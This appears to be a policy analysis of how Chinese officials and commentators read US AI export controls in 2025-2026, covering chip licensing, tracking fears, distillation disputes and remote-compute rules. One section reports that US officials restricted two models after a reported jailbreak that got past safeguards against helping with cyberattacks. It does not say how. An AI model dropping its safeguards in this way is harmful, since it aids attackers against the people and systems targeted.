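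Later events supported the first half of this reading. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete AI technology packages for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) described Washington as promoting American systems abroad while using a tiered review to tighten access to advanced chips. By that account, the US still ranked countries after withdrawing the diffusion rule. But CICIR's prediction that controls on China would only increase was too simple, because two months after the withdrawal the US government told Nvidia that it would license sales of the H20.

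Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University in Shanghai saw more of a break with Biden. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (2025), they wrote that American AI policy now put innovation first, minimized regulation and had lost much of its concern with ethics. They also thought sanctions had become more systematic. Unlike the ministries, they looked for common ground and saw considerable room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety.

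### Anger over Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One warned that supplying chips to train AI models for Chinese companies could require a licence. 段 and colleagues explained that this applied only when the supplier knew the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Another listed warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips to China.

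The third, which angered Beijing most, concerned advanced chips made by Chinese companies and named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) advised clients that the prohibition on using, selling or exporting these chips covered everyone, including non-Americans.

BIS relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone from buying, using, selling, transporting or financing a controlled item that they know is connected with a violation of US export rules. According to the law firm O'Melveny, BIS argued that Huawei's chips had probably been designed or made with illegally obtained American software or technology, so a later buyer could break the rules by using them. BIS's first announcement went further and said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates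 US export controls, as Global Times' *US claim of using Huawei AI chips 'anywhere' breaks its export controls* (2025) reported. BIS had published an updated announcement by 16 May.

Until then, the chip controls had mainly stopped China from buying American technology, but this guidance discouraged people from using a Chinese product, even inside China. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade told *Global Times* that the United States was using its power to stop other countries from choosing alternative technologies. The China Academy (2025), an English-language site for Chinese commentary, asked why Washington did not "drop the pretense" and target China directly. It pointed out that the guidance named Chinese advanced chips as its subject, whereas earlier rules had used more abstract language.

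The guidance gave Chinese critics a better argument than the diffusion rule had. Its legal basis was the illegal origin of technology, and it had no equivalent of the rule's passage on safety mitigations. It would also be an odd way to gain time for alignment, because Huawei could sell in China any chips that foreigners were afraid to buy, giving Chinese developers more computing power.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi called the American guidance on Ascend chips an attempt at "a complete blockade on China's chips", according to *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025), from a newsletter on Chinese politics. On 21 May China's Ministry of Commerce went beyond its usual protests and warned that any organisation or individual that carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be breaking China's Law on Countering Foreign Sanctions and would be legally responsible. A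 foreign company that risked breaking American law by using Ascend chips now also risked breaking Chinese law if it cooperated with American investigators.

Bishop linked the anger to China's hopes of supplying AI to developing countries. DeepSeek had given China a good model that anyone could use for free, and China could eventually have supplied its own chips too. But in January the Carnegie Endowment had found no sign that Huawei had equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Bishop expected China's chip production to fall short of its own needs for several years. The guidance threatened the sales China hoped to make later more than its sales in 2025.

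## What did Chinese commentators conclude from licensed sales of H20 and H200 chips?

Chinese commentators described the licensed sales as an attempt to keep China dependent on American technology, and state media warned that Washington might be able to track the chips or switch them off. The sales also gave critics who called the safety rationale a pretext their simplest argument, which was that a government would not sell something it considered dangerous for a share of the revenue. Beijing was worried enough about dependence to discourage purchases, and few of the chips Washington approved seem to have reached the mainland by December 2026.

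### How the H20 came to have a price

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the October 2023 limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is about half the main threshold of 4,800. The rule also had a lower tier, which required sellers to China to at least notify BIS. That tier covered chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density was at least 3.2. The H20 was outside this tier too, because its TPP was 32 below 2,400 and its density is about 2.9.

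In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, as well as any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, regardless of total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

The US government changed its mind in July. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an American essay on the new policy, attributes the change to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as leverage in that summer's trade talks with Beijing. In those talks, Washington wanted, among other things, a steady supply of Chinese rare earths, metals that many electronic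 and military products need.

On 11 August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China. He said he had first asked for 20 percent, and called the H20 obsolete. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. At the end of August, Nvidia said the government had not yet published a rule implementing the arrangement.

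The H20 never earned the US government much. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, and the government's 15 percent share of that would be $7.5 million.

### Dependence as the aim

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the best evidence for the Chinese view in July 2025. He told CNBC that China would get only America's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Phenomenal World reports that the remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, and links their anger to Britain's use of gunboats in the nineteenth century to force China to accept imported opium.

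Software makes such dependence possible. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which does not run on Huawei's chips. A company that changes suppliers has to rewrite and retest its code. The more code it has written for Nvidia, the more switching costs, and the more damage the US government can do by stopping sales. Chinese buyers had already seen Washington stop sales of the H20 in April and allow them again in July.

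Huang and Guo (2025) made a broader version of the argument in *Future tech competition*, an opinion article in *China Daily*. Huang Jing is a professor at Shanghai International Studies University and Guo Haoning works for a consultancy. They wrote that Washington was moving from a technology blockade to a plan to dominate world markets by supplying chips, computing power, models and development tools while it was still ahead, so that other countries came to rely on them. Their main examples were from the Gulf, where the United States had agreed to export 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to a Saudi company and planned to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 a year. They thought these sales would discourage investment in Chinese alternatives.

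Huang and Guo published this ten days after Trump confirmed the 15 percent share, but mention neither the share nor the H20. They focus on strategy and think the United States still wants to contain the growth of Chinese high technology. They are less reliable on some details. For example, they say the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 broadly banned exports of high-end chips to China, but it mainly subsidised factories in America.

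Refusing to sell China some chips and selling it others could both serve containment. A country that wants to stay ahead might refuse the chips its rival cannot replace and sell those its rival will soon be able to make, which is roughly what Lutnick described. But anyone who reads both as containment has to say what would count against that reading. It would be hard to defend if Washington sold China its newest chips without conditions, or stopped discouraging other countries from buying Huawei's. The United States had done neither by December 2026, although allowing H200 sales was a step towards the first.

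### Tracking and remote shutdown

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20 and to hand over documents. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The regulator did not say it had found one. It cited American legislators who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who, it said, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature.

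The regulator had correctly described what US legislators were proposing. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Eight days before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring the same idea.

Verifying a chip's location does not require a hidden transmitter. A server at a known place can send the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is:

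distance ≤ 300 × t / 2 kilometres

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. This check would help to catch smugglers, but Washington would learn little from it about an H20 that Nvidia had sold lawfully to a company in Beijing, because the licence would already name the buyer.

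Remote shutdown would be much more serious for a lawful buyer than location tracking. It requires an additional function, such as one that stops the chip from working unless its maker regularly renews permission. The regulator mentioned both functions together, but the evidence it cited about legislators was mainly about location.

The state-run *People's Daily* took up the warning the next day in a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" (英伟达，让我怎么相信你？), which said the company had to produce convincing proof that its chips were secure. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. It added that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and that Chinese customers could choose not to buy it.

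David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, denied that the company's chips had backdoors or kill switches, and argued that building them in would endanger every customer. But outsiders cannot easily verify his denial, because a chip has tens of billions of transistors. Reuters then reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought smugglers might divert to China. The trackers were separate devices, mostly in the packaging, so the report did not show that Nvidia had altered its chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

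China therefore had good reason to suspect that the US government wanted exported chips to transmit their location, but the public evidence that the H20 could be tracked or switched off remotely was weak.

### What Beijing told companies to do

In August 2025 Chinese officials also discouraged companies from ordering the H20, above all for government work, and asked them why they could not use domestic chips. Phenomenal World attributes this pressure to Lutnick's remarks. Within weeks Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on the H20. In September the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for China. Some reports described this as a ban on all Nvidia chips. Reuters reported in November that the government had also barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres.

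By contrast, when MOFCOM commented on the H20 in July, it called on the United States to give up zero-sum thinking and remove more of its restrictions. The two positions are compatible, since China could want the legal right to buy American chips while limiting how freely its companies used it. Officials could adjust the number of purchases as domestic production grew.

### The H200 and the 25 percent

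On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he had told Xi Jinping the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the US government would receive 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 and clearly exceeded the old export limits.

| Chip | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 threshold | US terms for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | About half | Licensed from August 2025, with a 15 percent share of revenue |
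| H200 | About 15,800 | 3.3 times | Licensed case by case from January 2026, with a 25 percent tariff |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 7.5 times | Not for sale |

The US government collects its money through a tariff, which avoids the ban on taxing exports. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia. Chips bound for China first enter the United States, where the importer pays a 25 percent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. They have to enter the country anyway for the laboratory tests required by BIS's January 2026 rule, which itself sets no price.

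Beijing's official reaction was mild. The day after Trump's announcement, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said only that China favoured cooperation that benefited both countries, and did not use the sale to argue that the original controls had been dishonest. In January, however, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 could not enter the country.

Beijing relaxed this a little in the summer. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited numbers of H200s. A few days later Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that very few had yet reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent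 followed in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, added that most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Later that month the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records showing that the US had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China (AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). That total counts approved sales, so it isn't directly comparable with the number of chips in storage.

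| What the figure counts | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips that companies asked to ship to China | Over 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Chips the Commerce Department approved | 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| H200s in storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained | About 10,000 | By November 2026 |
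| Nvidia's licensed sales to China of the H200 and related chips | $2.4 billion | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |

The stockpile and the sales figure are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales had included all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far less than an H200 sells for. Either the stockpile estimate is too high, or Nvidia had not counted most of those chips as sold in that quarter.

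On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. Its board chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, after reports of an affair with a woman allegedly linked to Chinese intelligence. The company reinstated him 11 days after his resignation was announced, and in early December he was again arguing for sales to China.

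### Does a price disprove the danger?

American critics also said the sales contradicted the security case. Phenomenal World reports that in July 2025 a group of security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration told Lutnick that selling the H20 was "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's military and economic advantage. After the 15 percent deal, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that it made American security principles look negotiable for a fee. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in December 2026 that Jensen Huang had spent years increasing Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

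These critics and the Chinese ones see the same contradiction between selling the chips and calling them dangerous, but one group concludes that the chips are not dangerous and the other that the government should not have sold them. The sale alone doesn't show which is right, because governments sometimes sell dangerous things, including weapons, in exchange for money or something else the buyer has.

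The United States seems to have had several motives for allowing the sales. According to Bessent, the H20 was part of a bargain with China, which could cut off America's supply of rare earths. A government that gives up some security under pressure may still have believed in the danger. Money looks less important, at least in hindsight. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise at most $600 million, a trivial sum for the US government. The same sales were about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in that quarter. Both the government and Nvidia had hoped for more, though. Jensen Huang put China's AI market at $50 billion, and Bessent called the 15 percent deal a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries.

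The 25 percent fee would keep H200s from a Chinese weapons laboratory only if it deterred the buyer, which it probably would not when chips are so scarce. Any protection comes from the licence conditions, such as the volume limit and customer checks, and depends on how strictly the Commerce Department applied them.

The records partly support both sides. The department approved about a quarter of the chips that companies wanted to ship, which suggests it was doing more than collecting money, though the rest may have been awaiting a decision. But 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent, were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubted there had been any serious security review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*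 cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. The department told Reuters that its rule imposed significant additional security requirements.

All this is fairly good evidence that in 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration thought the danger from these chips was small enough to accept in exchange for commercial and diplomatic gains. It is much weaker evidence about the officials who wrote the controls of 2022 and 2023. They refused sales that Nvidia badly wanted to make, and tightened the rules when the company redesigned its chips. They would hardly have done that if their main motive was to earn money for American companies. They may have wanted to hold China back for other reasons, but the sale of the H20 three years later, under another president, cannot show that.

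The sales are also weak evidence of the motives of safety advocates outside government. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, opposed them, so a Chinese critic who doubts his sincerity needs other evidence, such as Anthropic's commercial interests.

Two of the Chinese arguments also weaken each other. One is that the chips may contain a hidden off switch, and the other is that the sales prove the United States never really feared Chinese military AI. If the United States could disable the chips in a crisis, selling them would be much less dangerous, so the sales would be consistent with a real fear of it.

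Beijing's own conduct shows why a government's decision to allow chip sales is weak evidence of its motives. Its regulator called the H20 a possible security risk in 2025, and a year later officials allowed selected companies to buy limited numbers of the more powerful H200. The warning about backdoors may have been only a way to protect Huawei, or officials may have believed there was some risk and accepted it because ByteDance and Tencent badly needed the computing power. Chinese readers who find the second explanation plausible should accept that US officials could also have believed in a risk and still licensed sales.

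### The security case for selling

Supporters of the sales say selling weaker chips to China helps US security. They expect Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia to buy less from Huawei, leaving Huawei with less money for research and less practice in making chips. They also expect developers to keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, so that Huawei's remain harder to use. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued in July 2025 that it would be a mistake to hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for much of it with an inferior chip.

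Jensen Huang repeated the argument to Congress in December 2026. He wrote that banning all sales would push China to expand its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), but he accepted that national security requires some limits on what Nvidia can sell. The article, by the Associated Press, also notes Nvidia's financial interest.

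On this view, Chinese dependence on US chips is a security aim, so Lutnick's remark, however offensive, does not contradict the security case. Lutnick and the Chinese commentators largely agree that dependence was the purpose of the sales, but they disagree about whether the United States is entitled to seek it.

Whether the policy would work depends on whether demand or production limits Chinese chipmakers' sales. If Huawei could make more AI chips but lacks customers, each Nvidia sale may replace one of Huawei's. If Huawei already sells all it can make, Nvidia's chips add to China's computing power and Huawei loses little. The second case seems closer to the truth for 2025 and 2026, because the US restricts the machines and memory that Huawei needs, and Chinese companies wanted more chips than domestic makers could supply. Nvidia's sales might still hurt Huawei once it can make enough chips,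 because developers would still be used to Nvidia's CUDA software.

The argument is also stronger for the H20 than for the H200. The H20 adds little to China's ability to train large models, while the H200 adds far more, so the US gives up much more by selling it for the same possible effect on Huawei.

Beijing can also defeat the policy by refusing the chips, because Chinese companies cannot become dependent on H200s that sit in a Hong Kong warehouse. Huawei then keeps the customers who would have bought them. Jensen Huang's critics can argue that China was determined to build its own chip industry whatever Nvidia sold. Huang can reply that China became determined because of years of American restrictions, and that the sales came too late.

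## How did China read the 2026 controls on models and rented computing power?

Chinese companies can benefit from American chips without importing them, by training their own models on the outputs of American ones or by renting computing power in a third country. In 2026 the US government acted against both practices, and in June it issued an order that briefly cut foreigners off from two American models. China's ministries mostly gave their usual answer, that Washington was abusing the idea of national security to suppress competitors. They said little about the June order, although its stated reason was closer to AI safety than those given for any chip rule.

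### The dispute over distillation

On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company said this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, though it accepted that distillation is often legitimate. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, it also said the episode strengthened the case for chip controls, because distillation on this scale takes a lot of compute.

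Congress and the White House took up the accusation in April. The House Select Committee on China, in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), accused China of extracting abilities from American developers through "industrial-scale fraud". A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, made a similar accusation in a memorandum. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) adds that a House committee approved a bill against the theft of AI models, and that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

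The Foreign Ministry responded first. On 24 April, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American claims "utterly groundless", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). MOFCOM issued its denial on 27 July, after Moonshot had released a new model, Kimi K3. DW (2026) reported that Kratsios said Moonshot had made the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 and had probably trained it on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot said the improvement came from its own changes to the model's architecture.

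MOFCOM said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called them "AI hegemonism". It pointed out that Chinese models had come out very soon after American ones, presumably to suggest there had been no time to copy them. This is weak evidence in Moonshot's case, since Fable 5 was available before 12 June and Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July. The ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* noted that MOFCOM flatly denied distillation while calling it widespread in both countries. The two statements could both be true, but a company that had never distilled American models would not need the second as a defence.

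The Fudan article gives examples of the double standard. Stanford and Berkeley researchers trained early models on data from OpenAI's GPT models, and the American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor admitted this only after developers found the Chinese model's name in its responses. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic's complaint was about false accounts on a service it refused to sell to Chinese companies. Composer 2 shows that American companies also benefit from Chinese work, but it is not evidence against the charge of fraud.

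Fudan University also argues that distillation can't explain China's progress. A developer can train a model to imitate another model's answers on particular tasks, but can't learn from those answers how to design an efficient architecture, and DeepSeek has published several such designs of its own. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that Chinese models are mere copies, though a company could both distil and innovate.

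MOFCOM came closer to addressing the false accounts on 9 September, a day after three US security agencies issued an advisory on distillation. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* says the agencies named six Chinese companies. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), MOFCOM complained that some American AI companies impose unfair user agreements, including broad geographic restrictions. It suspected Washington of using the accusations to endorse those terms. In effect, MOFCOM was disputing the companies' right to refuse Chinese customers. It also said the United States was pursuing an industrial monopoly under the pretext of fighting distillation, and wanted to keep a monopoly on computing power (算力垄断).

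AI safety was only a small part of the American case. Just Security, an American site on law and security, argued that Chinese developers were getting advanced abilities without paying the computing, engineering and safety costs that had produced them. Its main concern was that those abilities would reach China's armed forces and intelligence services. The charge of monopoly does not fit all of American policy. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the White House in July defended open-weight models, which anyone can download, while accusing Moonshot.

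### Xiao Qian on "tools of exclusion"

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, saw the dispute as part of a broader change in how the United States governs AI. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026) began with the House committee's report. Xiao wrote that beliefs like those in the report, whether or not they are fully substantiated, lead Washington to treat competition in technology less as a matter of innovation and more as one of national security.

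Xiao gives the example of distillation, a way of making models cheaper. It was at first a question of technique and intellectual property. Its legal status was unclear, and American companies had used similar methods among themselves. It became a national security problem when some US policymakers and companies argued that others could use distilled models for cyber operations, disinformation or war.

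Xiao thinks American AI policy as a whole has shifted in the same way, from a focus on AI safety, which for Xiao includes ethical risks and harm from algorithms, to a focus on strategic competition and control of technology. American officials still talk about safety, but it is "increasingly fused with national security considerations". Xiao wrote this in English, so the point does not depend on the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security.

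In Xiao's view, developing countries bear much of the burden. They can either join a system that a few foreign companies run and accept its rules, or spend years and a lot of money building their own. International discussions that once dealt with ethics, transparency and safety become contests for advantage, and the world's technology may split into rival blocs. This makes cooperation harder, but it also makes talks on military AI and infrastructure security more urgent. China loses some access to foreign technology but gains a reason to build a complete AI industry at home, and it still has an interest in an open international system.

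Xiao therefore asks how to prevent "security narratives from becoming tools of exclusion". If governments keep using standards, regulations and controls on capabilities mainly to raise barriers, Xiao expects those already ahead to entrench their advantages while everyone else faces growing constraints. Xiao asks governments to balance security with openness, not to give it up, and suggests that China's combination of development and risk management might help.

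This argument is more careful than MOFCOM's because it does not require American fears to be false. A government can sincerely fear something and still respond by shutting out people who pose no danger. But the argument describes the history of general AI policy better than that of the chip controls. BIS justified the chip controls by citing weapons and surveillance from the beginning, so there was little safety concern for national security to absorb. Xiao also gives no test for when an exclusion is justified. If a model can help people break into banks, keeping some people away from it may be a reasonable safety measure.

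### The order on two Anthropic models

Seven weeks after Xiao's article appeared, BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The reason was a possible "jailbreak", a way to make a model ignore its safeguards, here those against helping with cyberattacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, called the order the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train it.

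Safety research includes preventing safeguard failures, in which a model does something its developer tried to block. But officials were worried about a person misusing the model, not about the model pursuing aims of its own.

The reason is hard to assess. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, wrote three days later that the government had not published its letter. Officials had acted after another company reported jailbreaking Mythos. Anthropic called this a narrow misunderstanding and said other widely available models behaved the same way. A security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research.

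Hoefer distinguished two standards the government might have been using. The first restricts a model only if it would add to what an adversary can already do. Anthropic's defence relied on this standard, which would keep controls rare but require officials to know what every rival model can do. The second restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have the same one. This is easier to administer and lets officials act before an ability has spread too far to take back, but it could cover nearly every leading model. Foreign customers could then lose almost any advanced American model at short notice.

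China's commerce and foreign ministries had responded to each round of chip controls within days, but they appear to have made no formal statement about this order. One likely reason is that the order changed little for China. Anthropic had refused to serve Chinese-owned companies since September 2025, so the order mainly cut off users in countries that still had access to the models.

The Chinese developer Z.ai saw the order as an opportunity. On 13 June it released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any company download the model and run it on its own computers, and advertised "borderless access". A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese developer promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. They are probably right about the advertising, but Z.ai must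 have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, because nobody can build such a model overnight.

Z.ai's promise holds for customers who have downloaded a model's weights, since a letter from Washington can't take the weights away. But nobody can recall the weights either if the model's safeguards turn out to be faulty, which was the problem officials thought they had found in Anthropic's models.

### Does the June order fit containment?

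The best evidence for a containment reading is a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Hoefer notes that the report relied on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue. If the report is true, China was part of the reason for the order. Even then, officials would have been responding to a particular intrusion rather than trying to hold back a whole country.

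Most of the other evidence counts against reading the order as containment. The order treated British and Japanese users like Chinese ones, and in practice Americans lost access to the models too. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born, though some of them will be US citizens. A government that wanted its companies to stay ahead of China would be unlikely to lock many of their engineers out of their best models. The order also gave Z.ai free publicity, and the government lifted it after 18 days.

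The order looks more like a hurried response to a cyber scare than an attempt to contain China. Its scope does not closely match the danger, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. BIS probably drew the line at nationality because its powers concern exports, which under US rules can include giving technology to a foreigner inside the country. Officials used a national security law to deal with a safety problem and excluded people by nationality. Xiao's argument describes this better than the charge of containment does.

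The order is poor evidence of why Washington restricts chips, because it was aimed at foreigners in general, while the chip rules are openly aimed at China. A Chinese critic could still use the episode to argue that depending on American technology is dangerous, and many people in allied countries would now agree.

### Renting chips abroad

The November rule again dealt with China. Earlier in the year, BIS had issued guidance on chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Beijing criticised the guidance, but Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers saw it as a clarification of existing rules.

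The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power, meaning more than 12,000,000 TPP, to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. With 16-bit numbers, and at 40 percent of peak speed, chips at that threshold would perform:

(12,000,000 / 16) × 10^12 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations a second

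At that rate, they would need about four years to do the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the largest Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. The threshold therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips for small models and modest services, but not enough to train anything close to the best models in a reasonable time.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts renting significant computing power to Chinese companies after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. Data centres already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case. It exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat.

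Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. These reports are due monthly, according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower status under its export rules for countries that tolerate evasion.

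BIS listed the dangers as new weapons, cyberattacks and espionage, disinformation, and "algorithmic theft". It did not mention failing safeguards or loss of control, though the June order had been issued only five months earlier. According to Morrison Foerster, the same rule deleted the diffusion rule's unused control on model weights.

### How the ministries answered in November

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Foreign Ministry both responded on 17 November. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes MOFCOM as saying that the United States had stretched the concept of national security and "arbitrarily interfered" in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's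 *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

The charge of long-arm jurisdiction is easier to support against these controls than against the earlier chip rules. A Malaysian company may now need American permission to rent computing power to a Chinese customer, even if the company already owns the machines and they never leave Malaysia. BIS considers this a logical extension of its existing controls because renting a chip gives a customer much the same computing power as buying one. That explains why the rule is useful to Washington, but Beijing objects that Washington has no right to regulate the transaction.

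Guo also said that the United States was unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries. BIS did say that it wanted to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, and it did not limit this to companies with military customers. But someone who wanted to damage Chinese technology companies in general would not exempt their recommendation systems, which are central to online shopping and social media. Neither ministry mentioned the exemption or the case-by-case review in its reported remarks.

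They also did not mention an exemption in the rule that would have helped their case. American operators in the five countries can import chips without the new licence, while local competitors have to apply for one. BIS may have good reason to think American companies are less likely to divert chips to China, but the exemption also gives those companies an advantage over the local data centre industry.

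MOFCOM added that the rule departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that Thursday, the day the rule took effect. The ministry promised countermeasures, a more definite term than the "necessary measures" of 2023, but only if the United States insisted "on going its own way". Because the threat was conditional and the meeting was two days away, Beijing could still bargain before retaliating.

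## Why do Chinese commentators call the safety case a pretext?

Chinese commentators who call the safety case a pretext usually have Anthropic in mind, because it argues for chip controls more prominently than any other American developer. They complain that it asks more restraint of China than of the United States, openly wants a long American lead and competes with cheaper Chinese models. They also find it suspicious that Anthropic published its proposals close to meetings between the two presidents and to its own planned stock market listing. These are good reasons to think the company has motives besides safety, but weaker reasons to doubt that it believes in the danger.

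### What the critics accept

Even fierce critics of Anthropic often accept that AI is dangerous. *Global Times* published an editorial on 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. The Chinese text agreed that AI had brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and called this a problem for all humanity. The newspaper objected to the essay's measures against China, which it said made the essay a "Cold War playbook" (冷战剧本). In a passage quoted by *The Straits Times*, it said Amodei's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

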